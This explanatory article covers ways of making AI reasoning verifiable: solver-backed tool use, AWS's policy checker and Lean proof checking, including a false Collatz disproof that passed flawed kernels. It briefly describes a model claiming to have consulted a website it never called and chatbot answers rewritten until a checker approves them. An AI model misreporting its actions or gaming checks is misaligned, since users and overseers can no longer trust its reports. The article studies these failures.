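# Combining neural-symbolic reasoning, tool use and interpretability to make AI reasoning correct and verifiable

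## The three methods and the places where an answer can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers set those weights by training the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves the answer. The steps read like an argument, but nothing in how the model produces them forces each one to follow from the last.

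In practice, language models reason unevenly. *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs*, from Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, describes models that solve hard maths problems but make mistakes in trivial logic. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) attributes this unevenness to small approximation errors that build up inside the network, so a model can solve one reasoning task and fail at a very similar one. He is arguing for a rival approach, and newer models probably fail less often than those in the studies he cites. His point still holds, because even a very good model's chain of thought comes with no guarantee of being correct.

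Researchers have proposed using formal systems to check inferences, outside tools to compute or look up facts, and interpretability methods to show how a model reached its answer.

### The three methods

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules that have a defined meaning, such as logic or a program. The usual reason for combining them, given in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), is that networks generalise well from partial and noisy data but often lack explicit reasoning, while symbolic methods reason soundly but become brittle when information is incomplete.

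Henry Kautz's "Tools Are All You Need", in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (edited by Nerode and Liu, 2024), gives a small worked example. Three houses, A, B and C, stand in a row. Alice, Bob and Charles own one each, and each house has a bird, a cat or a dog. Alice has the cat, the dog is not next door to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-4 put the dog in A and the cat in B, which breaks the clue that they are not next door to each other. Kautz then wrote a prompt that told GPT-4 how to call a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formal constraints can all be true together. GPT-4 translated the puzzle into 33 short formulas such as "if Alice owns house A, the cat lives in house A". The solver returned an arrangement that satisfied all of them (Alice and the cat in A, Charles and the bird in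 B, Bob and the dog in C), and GPT-4 translated the result back into English.

In tool use, a language model calls an outside program, such as a search engine, calculator or code interpreter, and uses the result. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, *llm tools*, describe the process as a loop. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model either answers a question directly or outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it. Ordinary code then runs the tool and passes the output back to the model, which again either answers or requests a tool. For example, if someone asks for the current share price of a company, the model can't get it from its training data, so it outputs a request with the company's ticker symbol. A program fetches the price, and the model includes it in its answer.

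Interpretability methods use a model's internal activity to find out how it produced an output. As a network processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and researchers can record those lists. If they do this while a model answers several thousand questions with known answers, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the numbers alone which of the model's answers were right. They can then test the probe on new questions. Stanford Law School lists as an open question whether such a classifier can detect the correct answer inside a model that is about to write a wrong one. If it can, the error arose somewhere between what the model had learned and what it wrote.

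Interpretability methods such as probes examine the model, whereas the other two methods use tools such as solvers and search engines to work on the user's question. D'Avila Garcez notes that researchers extract rules from a trained network to make sense of the network, not to represent the real world. If the network has learned something false, the extracted rule will also be false, and a more accurate extraction will reproduce the error more closely.

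### What counts as neurosymbolic

Attempts to join logic and neural networks go back to the late 1980s. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), d'Avila Garcez and Lamb reviewed twenty years of this work, most of it called "neural-symbolic integration", and wrote "neurosymbolic" as a single word to mark the field's coming of age. Much of the research was integrative, meaning that researchers translated logical rules into a network's weights, or into the score that training reduces, and extracted rules from the network afterwards. In a hybrid system, the network and the symbolic program stay separate and pass results back and forth. Kautz's puzzle-solver is a hybrid, as is any language model whose output goes to a separate proof checker.

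Kautz proposed a taxonomy of neurosymbolic systems at a conference in 2020, and it now has six patterns. In the first, a network takes symbols as input and produces symbols as output, as in machine translation. In the second, a symbolic program calls a network, as a game engine does when it uses a learned evaluation of a position. In the third, a network passes structured output to a symbolic stage. In the other three, developers compile rules into a network's training, force its predictions to fit a fixed symbolic scheme, or build reasoning steps into its architecture. The first pattern covers every language model. D'Avila Garcez doesn't think that symbolic input and output make a language model neurosymbolic, but he does count a model that writes code which a computer then executes.

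The field has no accepted definition of neurosymbolic AI, so *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) offers a formal one. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". The sharpest disagreement is over tools. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet require a system to contain an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations. Those operations must constrain, check or otherwise take a direct part in training or inference. Document retrieval and tool calls that are not coupled to training or inference in this way count only as "adjacent context". A chain of thought also counts as symbolic only if it has a defined structure and a program can check or execute it.

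Kautz argues that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true artificial intelligence, and he says he means his paper's title literally. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division between quick, effortless thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He argues that a language model can do the quick kind, in which he includes translating English into logic. Theorem provers, the product of 70 years' work, already do the slow kind, and he says that rebuilding one inside a neural network would be "computationally perverse". (The draft is from August 2024; his University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, lists the paper under 2025, in *AI Magazine*.) His evidence is three puzzles, and in two of them GPT-4 set up the wrong problem until Kautz explained how to set up the right one. This shows that a model can translate puzzles into logic with coaching, which is much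 less than the title claims.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kautz's own experiment passes the test that Mättas and colleagues set, because the formula is an explicit symbolic object and the solver operates on it by fixed rules. A plain web search would fail, because the search engine returns text and no fixed rules govern how the model uses it. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, are more permissive and let any computer program serve as the symbolic part. They add that reliability then depends on the model selecting the right tool and combining the results of several calls, as well as on the tool being correct, and they describe both of the model's tasks as often brittle. Gary Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, likewise treats choosing the right tools for the job as central to a good hybrid.

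Some systems contain a component that can reject a wrong answer, while others only give the model more to read. For correctness, this difference matters more than what the system is called. Mättas and colleagues warn that people now use "grounding" to mean merely attaching search results or citations, which does not by itself guarantee that an answer is correct.

### Correct and verifiable

An answer is verifiable when someone can establish whether it is correct without taking the model's word for it. A verifiable answer can still be wrong. GPT-4's unaided answer to the house puzzle was wrong but very easy to verify, since anyone who checks it against the clues will see that it wrongly puts the dog next door to the cat. A model may also give a correct answer that the user can't verify, such as a bare "no" to a question about travel rules, with no source or working for the traveller to inspect.

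A formal check doesn't necessarily show that an answer follows from the facts. In another of Kautz's puzzles, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and we aren't told whether Anne is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. GPT-4 first gave the solver both the facts and the conclusion as constraints. From that input, a solver can determine only whether the facts and the conclusion are compatible. A "yes" on that basis would have been correct, but the check would not have proved it, because many statements are compatible with the facts without following from them.

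The valid way to show that a conclusion C follows from assumptions A is to use the solver to check whether "A and not C" can be true. If no assignment of true and false makes it true, the assumptions cannot hold while the conclusion fails. After Kautz explained this, GPT-4 negated the conclusion and the solver reported that the formula was unsatisfiable. The "yes" was now based on a proof, though its wording could have been the same without one.

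An answer can also be verified without anyone understanding how the system found it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical proofs and submits them to Lean, whose proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules of its logic. Chiatti and colleagues note that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes one lemma (an intermediate result) over another. A mathematician doesn't need that explanation to be sure the proof holds, but it would help her predict where the system will fail next.

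### Five places where an answer can fail

Suppose an American traveller types on 1 October 2026, "My passport expires 05/06/2027. Can I fly out on 20 November?" Suppose the flight lands the same day and the destination requires visitors' passports to be valid for six months after arrival, which would be until 20 May 2027. Americans write the month first, so the passport expires on 6 May 2027. The correct answer is no, because the passport expires two weeks too early.

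A model can misread the question before it starts reasoning. If it takes the date in the British order, it gets 5 June, reasons flawlessly from there, and answers yes. In a system that uses formal logic, reading the question includes formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language. The formal text should mean the same as the ordinary text, a property called translation fidelity. Kautz found a failure of fidelity with a published puzzle about four ambassadors and their ties. The puzzle never states that no two ambassadors share a job or a nationality, because people who do such puzzles take it for granted. GPT-4 also left the rule out of its encoding, which allows a solver to give two ambassadors the same job or nationality. The solver could not detect that a rule was missing from its input, but Kautz could repair the encoding because he knew what kind of puzzle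 it was.

An answer can also go wrong in its factual premises. If the model applies a three-month rule when the country has a six-month rule, the passport would only need to be valid until 20 February, and the answer would again be yes. Checking the logic will not catch this error, because a valid argument can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. A search tool is the natural remedy, provided it finds the current rule for the traveller's nationality.

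The next place an answer can go wrong is the inference. A model with the right date and the right rule may still miscount, get 20 April instead of 20 May, and answer yes. Of the five failures, formal methods and calculators handle this one best. In a chain of rules such as A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, the hundredth step is as exact as the first, and d'Avila Garcez bases much of his case for symbolic reasoning on this.

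A checker can itself be wrong. For example, the model might pass the dates to a small program that mistakenly counts the six months from the day it runs instead of the day of arrival. Run on 1 October, the program requires validity only until 1 April, so it approves the trip and the traveller gets a wrong answer that appears verified. A checker should be sound, meaning that everything it accepts follows from the stated assumptions. A check can also work correctly but cover too little. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are what Chiatti and colleagues call empirical checks. They filter out bad programs but don't show what happens on inputs that nobody tried. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a verification result to mean what people take it to mean. For the passport, it includes the calendar program, the source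 of the rule and the reading of the date.

Finally, the explanation given to the user can be wrong. The system may correctly answer "no" but say that the traveller lacks a visa when the problem is her passport. She then applies for a visa, leaves the passport as it is, and gets turned away at the gate. Or the model may write that it consulted the government's website when the log contains no such call. Researchers use the term explanation faithfulness for how well a stated explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. Interpretability bears on this most directly because it provides evidence about the computation that doesn't come from the model's own description.

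An account can also overstate what a successful check established. In the house puzzle, GPT-4 reported the solver's arrangement as the solution, but the clues allow another. Alice and the cat stay in A, but Bob can have the bird in B and Charles the dog in C, since both houses are "to the right of Alice" and Kautz's formulas permit either. The solver had shown that its arrangement was possible, but asking who lives where implies that only one arrangement is. To check that, someone would have had to add a formula ruling out the first arrangement and run the solver again.

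## Checking a chatbot's answers against a written policy

Many questions people ask a company's chatbot are answered in a written policy, such as an airline's rules on refunds or an employer's rules on parental leave. If software can turn the policy into formal rules, a solver can check each of the chatbot's answers against them before anyone relies on it. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells such a checker, called Automated Reasoning checks. It is one of the guardrails (programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs) in Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models.

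AWS makes stronger claims for the checker in its announcements than in its technical documentation. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), which announced a trial version, promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules. The documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps. Language models first translate text into logic, and they may make mistakes. A solver then applies the rules in a validation step, which is the only step that carries a mathematical guarantee.

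### Turning the document into rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits the policy document into passages. Nearly all of the researchers work at AWS. A language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes them as rules over named variables. The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers, which handle numbers as well as true-or-false statements. If a rule is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and collects the rules into one policy model.

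AWS gives the example of an employer that offers parental leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service. The rule needs three variables: whether the employee is full-time, how many months she has worked there, and whether she qualifies. Each variable has an English description, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of months worked is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months, so AWS advises customers to spell out the conversion.

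The extracted rules can be wrong, so AWS tells customers to review them. For reviewers who don't read logic, the software puts each rule into a fixed English pattern ("if … then …"). It also warns about unused variables and contradictory rules, and produces a "fidelity report" that links every rule to the sentences that support it. Reviewers can have the solver generate scenarios from the rules and judge whether each one should be possible. No language model translates these scenarios, so any wrong scenario must come from an error in the rules.

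Exceptions are a common source of error. The AWS team tried the system on Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with the rule that a passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund. Further down, the policy lists circumstances in which such a passenger may get one. The language model turned the general rule and an exception for denied boarding into separate, unconnected rules, which contradicted each other for passengers who were denied boarding. The checker detected the contradiction, and a person had to repair it. The policy also offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but leaves unclear whether a passenger who flew anyway qualifies. Better translation would not have solved this problem, because only the airline can decide who qualifies.

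Reviewing this one policy took several hours. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report that a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which is a lot for anyone to read carefully. How the rules are presented to reviewers also matters. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to formal rules about who may use which cloud resources. On the hardest sub-task, a precise, readable summary of what the rules permitted raised their accuracy from 39% to 93%.

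### The solver's test

To check an answer, language models translate the question and answer into facts and claims, using the policy's variables. In an example from AWS, a full-time worker who has been employed for 18 months asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes. The facts are her full-time status and length of service, and the claim is that she qualifies.

The solver then applies the test that Kautz had to explain to GPT-4. A claim follows from the rules and facts if they cannot all be true when the claim is false. The solver also checks whether the rules, the facts and the claim can all be true. If they cannot, the rules contradict the claim. The two results together determine the verdict.

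| Can the rules, facts and claim all be true? | Can the rules, facts and negated claim all be true? | Verdict | AWS's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The claim follows | Valid |
| No | Yes | The rules contradict the claim | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Undetermined | Satisfiable |
| No | No | The facts conflict with the rules, or the rules with each other | Impossible |

Each verdict comes with evidence. If the claim follows from the rules or contradicts them, the service returns the rules responsible. If the claim is undetermined, the service returns one scenario in which it is true and one in which it is false, which often shows what the chatbot should have asked. Other labels cover text that the models translated in conflicting ways, text they couldn't translate, and input too complex to process.

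### A worked example

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days if the item is unopened, or within 90 days if it is faulty. A customer bought a kettle 45 days ago, opened it and found that it was faulty. The chatbot tells her that she can't have a refund. A correct translation of the policy is:

refund ⇔ (days ≤ 30 and unopened) or (days ≤ 90 and faulty)

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when". The facts are that days = 45, the kettle has been opened, and it is faulty. The claim is "not refund".

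The solver adds the negated claim, "refund", to the rule and the facts. All of these can be true together, because 45 is less than 90 and the kettle is faulty, so the chatbot's claim does not follow. The solver then replaces the negated claim with the original. The right-hand side of the rule is true, so "refund" must be true, but it is false under the claim. The rules therefore contradict the claim.

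If the customer had not mentioned the fault, the verdict would have been undetermined, because she gets her money back if the kettle is faulty but not if it works. In that case, the chatbot should ask her whether the kettle works.

Now suppose that the language model wrote "and" for "or" when it translated the policy:

refund ⇔ (days ≤ 30 and unopened) and (days ≤ 90 and faulty)

Under this rule, an item qualifies only if it is unopened, faulty and at most 30 days old. The kettle does not qualify, so "refund" must be false. When the solver adds the negated claim, it finds a contradiction and reports that the claim follows. The solver has made no mistake, but the chatbot's wrong answer now comes with a proof. A reviewer could still catch the error beforehand, because a generated scenario in which a faulty 45-day-old kettle gets no refund would look wrong to anyone who knows the policy.

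The result also depends on the two-way arrow. AWS recommends that most rules take a one-way, if-then form, which would specify when the shop owes a refund but not when it doesn't. With a one-way rule, the same "and" error would have produced "undetermined", which is much safer. However, one-way rules can't confirm a correct refusal. If the kettle had worked perfectly, the chatbot would have been right to refuse, but the verdict would still have been "undetermined". To confirm refusals, the policy model needs an "only", which the shop's sentence implies but doesn't state. GPT-4 left out the same kind of unstated rule when it encoded Kautz's puzzle about the ambassadors.

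Translation can also change the question, as in an example from the AWS paper. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, or 25% off if they pay partly with credits, which the park sells at 60 cents per dollar of credit. A $10 processing fee and 10% tax apply. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. She would pay $35.75 without credits, but buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total to about $35.34, which she can afford. An and colleagues report that two language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the "no". Both models are old now, but the solver's exact search is useful here.

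Even so, the solver returned only "undetermined" for the chatbot's "no", because the translation treated her use of credits as an unknown fact. In ordinary English, "Can I visit?" means "Is there any way for me to get in?" There is one, so the chatbot's answer was false. If the translation had captured this meaning of "can", the solver could have returned "contradicted".

### What the 99% figure measures

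AWS tries to catch mistranslated answers by having three language models translate each one separately. The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so formulas that look different but are logically equivalent count as agreeing. A translated claim's confidence score is the share of translations that support it. By default, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous unless all three agree. The comparison covers the chatbot's answer but not the policy, so in the kettle example, three models could agree on what the chatbot claimed and the solver would still test the claim against the rule with the wrong "and".

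An and colleagues tested the checker on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies. The answer was correct in 377 pairs. The team created most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a condition or negating the claim. Nobody had reviewed the extracted rules. The team ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and their main reported result was "99.4% soundness".

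The AWS team defines soundness as one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions. The checker made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. In logic, soundness is stricter and allows no exceptions. Under the team's definition, a checker that never approved anything would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67% on this test. The team acknowledges that the measure rewards abstention and also reports recall, the share of correct answers that the checker confirms. Recall was 14.9%, with 169 confirmations in 1,131 decisions on correct answers.

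The table gives the team's counts for several settings of the checker and for language models that judged the same answers directly.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | AWS's "soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Checker, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
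| Checker, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Language-model judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also removed 148 of the 317 correct ones. The translations agreed on the other ten wrong approvals. Agreement is therefore evidence of a good translation, but models can make the same translation error, and all the translations depend on the same policy model.

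Someone reading an approved answer most needs to know how often approvals are wrong. The checker's rate of 5.6% is only slightly better than the 7.3% of a single Claude model that approved nearly four times as many correct answers. The checker wrongly approved only ten answers, so the difference could easily be chance. An and colleagues reply that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often any given request will end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable, and the checker lets through far fewer wrong answers in total. The 5.6% also reflects a test in which a third of the answers were wrong. If a chatbot got only one answer in twenty wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of the checker's approvals would be wrong.

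The 2025 version of the paper gave similar results, with 99.2% soundness and 15.6% recall, and Bayless and colleagues described 99% soundness as unattainable by existing approaches. The later version's comparison undercuts that claim, because an older system called LINC reached 99.9% soundness, though it confirmed only 6.6% of correct answers. All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and the altered test set is not public. The team cautions that mechanically altered answers may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes.

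Human review appears to help a lot. On 62 test cases about the Ryanair policy, the checker wrongly approved two answers and confirmed 25% of the correct ones when it used the unreviewed rules. With the reviewed rules, it made no wrong approvals and confirmed 45.5% of the correct answers. But only 18 cases had wrong answers, and zero wrong approvals in 18 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. Reviewers had also run some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new to them.

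A chatbot can also use the checker's feedback to rewrite an answer that the solver didn't confirm. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of confirmed answers from 9% to 46%, mostly because the chatbot added conditions it had left out. Some of the gain could be false approvals, because the answers were rewritten to pass the check. A small test found few such errors. For 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, the checker approved one answer after up to ten rewrites. A panel of three language-model judges approved nine, and three other language-model methods approved all 14.

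### From whole problems to single steps

The approach behind the AWS checker became popular in 2023 with two research systems, LINC and Logic-LM. In LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, a language model translates premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some", and a theorem prover does the deduction. The paper reports significant gains on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, also translates the problem and passes it to a solver, and includes a step where the model refines its translation.

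Translation was the weak point of both Logic-LM and LINC when An and colleagues ran them on the policy questions. Logic-LM failed to produce a usable formalisation in 1,149 of 1,689 attempts and LINC in 696, compared with 5 for the AWS checker. Logic-LM and LINC were designed to translate a self-contained problem in one go, so long policy documents were a hard test for them. These failures are visible because the solver has no usable input, which makes them less dangerous than a formula that runs but means the wrong thing.

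To reduce such errors, LINC translates a problem several times and takes a majority vote on the prover's verdicts. The vote counts two translations as agreeing even if they reach the same verdict for different reasons. The AWS checker is stricter because it compares the logic itself. *VERUS-LM* (2025) has the model try again if the translated rules contradict one another, on the assumption that the model made a mistake. This would miss the clash in the Ryanair policy, because those two rules conflict only when the facts describe a passenger whom the airline refused to let board. It would also miss the "and" in the kettle example, because the wrong rule is consistent.

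Other researchers check an argument one step at a time. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly deduces that Adam is the engineer but then lists him as the teacher in its final answer. In their system, the model makes one small claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is a cat", and a program rejects any claim that conflicts with those it has already accepted. The program also works out simple consequences, such as that nobody else has the cat.

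SymStep, running on the small model Claude Haiku, solved 12 of 14 logic puzzles, and all 14 when the program also gave hints about which unknown to tackle next. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and Logic-LM solved none. On 15 problems from a law-school admission test, SymStep solved all 15, but so did Haiku when it answered directly. The test sets are tiny, and the hints seem to have mattered more than the checking. In a separate comparison, hints alone solved every puzzle, while checking alone solved 72%.

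SymStep's check is also weaker than the entailment test. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their program can accept an invented claim if it doesn't conflict with earlier ones. In the kettle example, if the customer had not yet mentioned the fault, a consistency check could accept the chatbot's answer of "no refund", but the entailment test would return "undetermined".

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each step for entailment and tries to determine whether a failure comes from the reasoning or the translation. The system encodes the argument twice, once by translating it directly and once by first restating each step more strictly, which is meant to expose hidden assumptions. If the two encodings diverge sharply, or if a failure disappears after a small rewording that preserves the meaning, the system attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise it attributes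 the failure to the reasoning and produces evidence such as a counterexample.

Cui and colleagues report that, on 240 human-verified examples, this detects flawed reasoning better than checking final answers or asking a language model to judge. They call reasoning "unfaithful" when a step doesn't follow, not when the text differs from the model's internal computation. Separating the causes helps because they need different repairs, and rewriting a sound argument to suit a bad translation would make matters worse. But the method can find a translation error only if its encodings differ on it. If both encodings contain the same misreading, the system will treat it as correct.

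*FOL-Proof* (2026) defines a faithful translation in a way that allows for ambiguity. A sentence may have several admissible readings, and a formula is faithful if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. The proposed checker can certify a formula, fail to find a matching reading, or abstain. It would catch an "and" that no reader of the shop's policy would accept. It would not settle Ryanair's five-hour rule, because "only if you didn't travel" and "whether or not you travelled" are both admissible readings. A certificate for one of them wouldn't show that the airline meant it.

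Developers can also avoid translating the policy by having experts write the rules and using a language model only to extract facts from the text, as Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) do in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*. Across eleven models and three tasks in law, science and medicine, they report a statistically significant overall improvement over giving a model examples and asking for the answer. Their legal task is to decide whether evidence is hearsay, which depends on whether someone is using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it asserts is true. The language model makes that judgement when it extracts the facts, and the rule engine only combines the results. Expert-written rules therefore remove the risk of a wrong "and" in the policy, but the model still does much of the difficult interpretation.

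### What a correct verdict leaves open

The solver may also have bugs. An "undetermined" verdict is easy to check, because anyone can substitute the values from the two scenarios into the rules. When the verdict is that a claim follows, the solver has found that no scenario makes the claim false, so there is no scenario to inspect. An and colleagues note that the service returns enough information for an outsider to repeat the proof with another theorem prover. That would expose a solver bug, but not a translation error, because the second prover would start from the same formulas.

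Even a perfect translation and a perfect solver can't correct a bad policy. If the shop extends its 90-day limit for faulty goods to 120 days and nobody updates the document, the solver will confirm that a customer with a faulty kettle on day 100 gets nothing. The same happens if consumer law gives her rights that the policy leaves out.

The facts about the customer come from the conversation, and the solver assumes they are true. If she says the kettle is faulty, the verdict means that the shop owes her a refund provided she is right. The shop's order records could confirm the date of purchase, but someone would have to examine the kettle to confirm the fault. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS also warns that the service validates whatever text it receives and offers no protection against manipulated input.

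Some questions depend on matters that no rule covers. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy accepts doctor's notes and has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may mark the claim as valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, but it doesn't block answers, so the company's own software has to read that list and decide whether to show the student the answer.

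## Machine-checked proofs of the Collatz and Riemann problems

Before a solver can check a shop's refund policy, someone has to settle what its English means. Mathematicians state their problems far more precisely, and for a famous problem somebody has often written the formal version already. A language model can then attempt the proof, even if its reasoning is unreliable, because a small program can decide whether the attempt succeeds. In July 2026 this arrangement produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written for the software Lean, and the checking program accepted it. In November it produced a proof, also written for Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The evidence that this proof is right is very strong.

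### From a model's draft to a checked proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Its designer, Leonardo de Moura, also created Z3, an SMT solver. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics that other Lean proofs can build on.

De Moura, in *Lean*, proves a theorem small enough to follow in full, that the square of an odd number is odd. A proof along the same lines looks like this:

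```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, m = 2 * j + 1

theorem odd_square (m : Nat) (h : IsOdd m) : IsOdd (m * m) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := h
  rw [hj]
  exists 2 * j * j + 2 * j
  lia
```

The first line defines a number m as odd if m = 2j + 1 for some j. The next line states the theorem, which assumes that m is odd, and the rest is the proof. The command "obtain" introduces j as the number for which m = 2j + 1, and "rw", short for "rewrite", replaces m with 2j + 1. The "exists" line then supplies 2j² + 2j as the number that shows the square is odd, and an automatic procedure called "lia" checks the arithmetic. If m is 7, for example, j is 3, the supplied number is 24, and 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.

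The four commands after "by" are instructions for building a proof. Lean carries them out and produces a proof term, a longer and much more basic object in which every step applies one of a few fixed rules. Lean treats each statement as a type, as "whole number" and "text" are types in programming, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the term only if that type is the statement of the theorem. De Moura's example of a wrong proof tries to show that 3 is odd by supplying 2 as the value of j. Lean rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, not 3.

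The kernel checks every proof term, whatever produced it. A bug in "lia" could produce a bad term, and a language model could write nonsense, but neither would become a theorem unless the kernel also failed. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, think this design suits AI because a small trusted program checks proof terms that nobody needs to trust. The model writes a proof, Lean returns the errors, and the model tries again. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments before one passes. If the kernel is sound, the flawed ones only waste computing time.

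### What has to be right

The kernel's acceptance of a proof establishes that the statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions. Concluding that the intended theorem is true also requires the rest of the trusted base to be correct.

The statement and the definitions it uses must express the intended problem. If the definition above were mistyped as m = j + 1, every positive number would count as "odd". The theorem would still be true, and the kernel would accept it with a suitable proof, but it would establish only that the square of a positive number is positive. The same failure of translation fidelity put a wrong "and" in the kettle policy. But in mathematics, a reader needs to inspect only the statement and its definitions, and can ignore the proof no matter how long it is.

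Axioms are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Working mathematicians rarely question the three standard ones, of which the best known is the axiom of choice, which lets them pick an element from any non-empty collection. An author can add more axioms, including the theorem he claims to prove. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an unfinished proof compile. Both are easy to spot, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and any use of "sorry" appears in that list.

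The kernel is small, but it can contain bugs. If a bug lets it accept a proof of "False", someone can use that proof to prove any statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Checking the axiom list doesn't protect against this, because such a proof can work without any extra axioms.

The rest of Lean is much larger than the kernel. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) warned that because Lean is a general-purpose programming language, malicious code in Lean itself or in someone's project can spoil the verification or even destroy files. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* how a flaw outside the kernel made Lean 4.33.1 mark a few lines of nonsense as a correct proof of the theorem. The company came across the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's next version fixes it.

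The checker also depends on the compiler that turned it into machine code and the processor that runs it. A random hardware error is very unlikely to make a bad proof pass, and even less likely to do so on several people's computers, so repeating the check removes most of the worry about hardware. Repetition does not protect against a fault that every copy of the software shares.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

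The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. From 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception.

Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, and published it on 25 July 2026. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language, Rust. By the usual standards of the field, the disproof had been checked more thoroughly than most mathematics.

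In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian reproduces much of the Lean developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The reduction showed that the argument did not depend on Collatz, since the same few lines would have "proved" any statement. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and new releases of Lean followed.

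The two programs had failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's kernel did not type-check one part of certain definitions, so an ill-formed expression there could pass. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one. Kumar's disproof passed both programs because its ill-formed expression exploited both omissions. Lean's front end, which processes proofs written in the ordinary way, makes the check that the kernel lacked, so a mathematician was unlikely to trigger the fault by accident. The developers classify it as an implementation error, meaning that the rules of Lean's logic were correct but the program did not enforce one of them.

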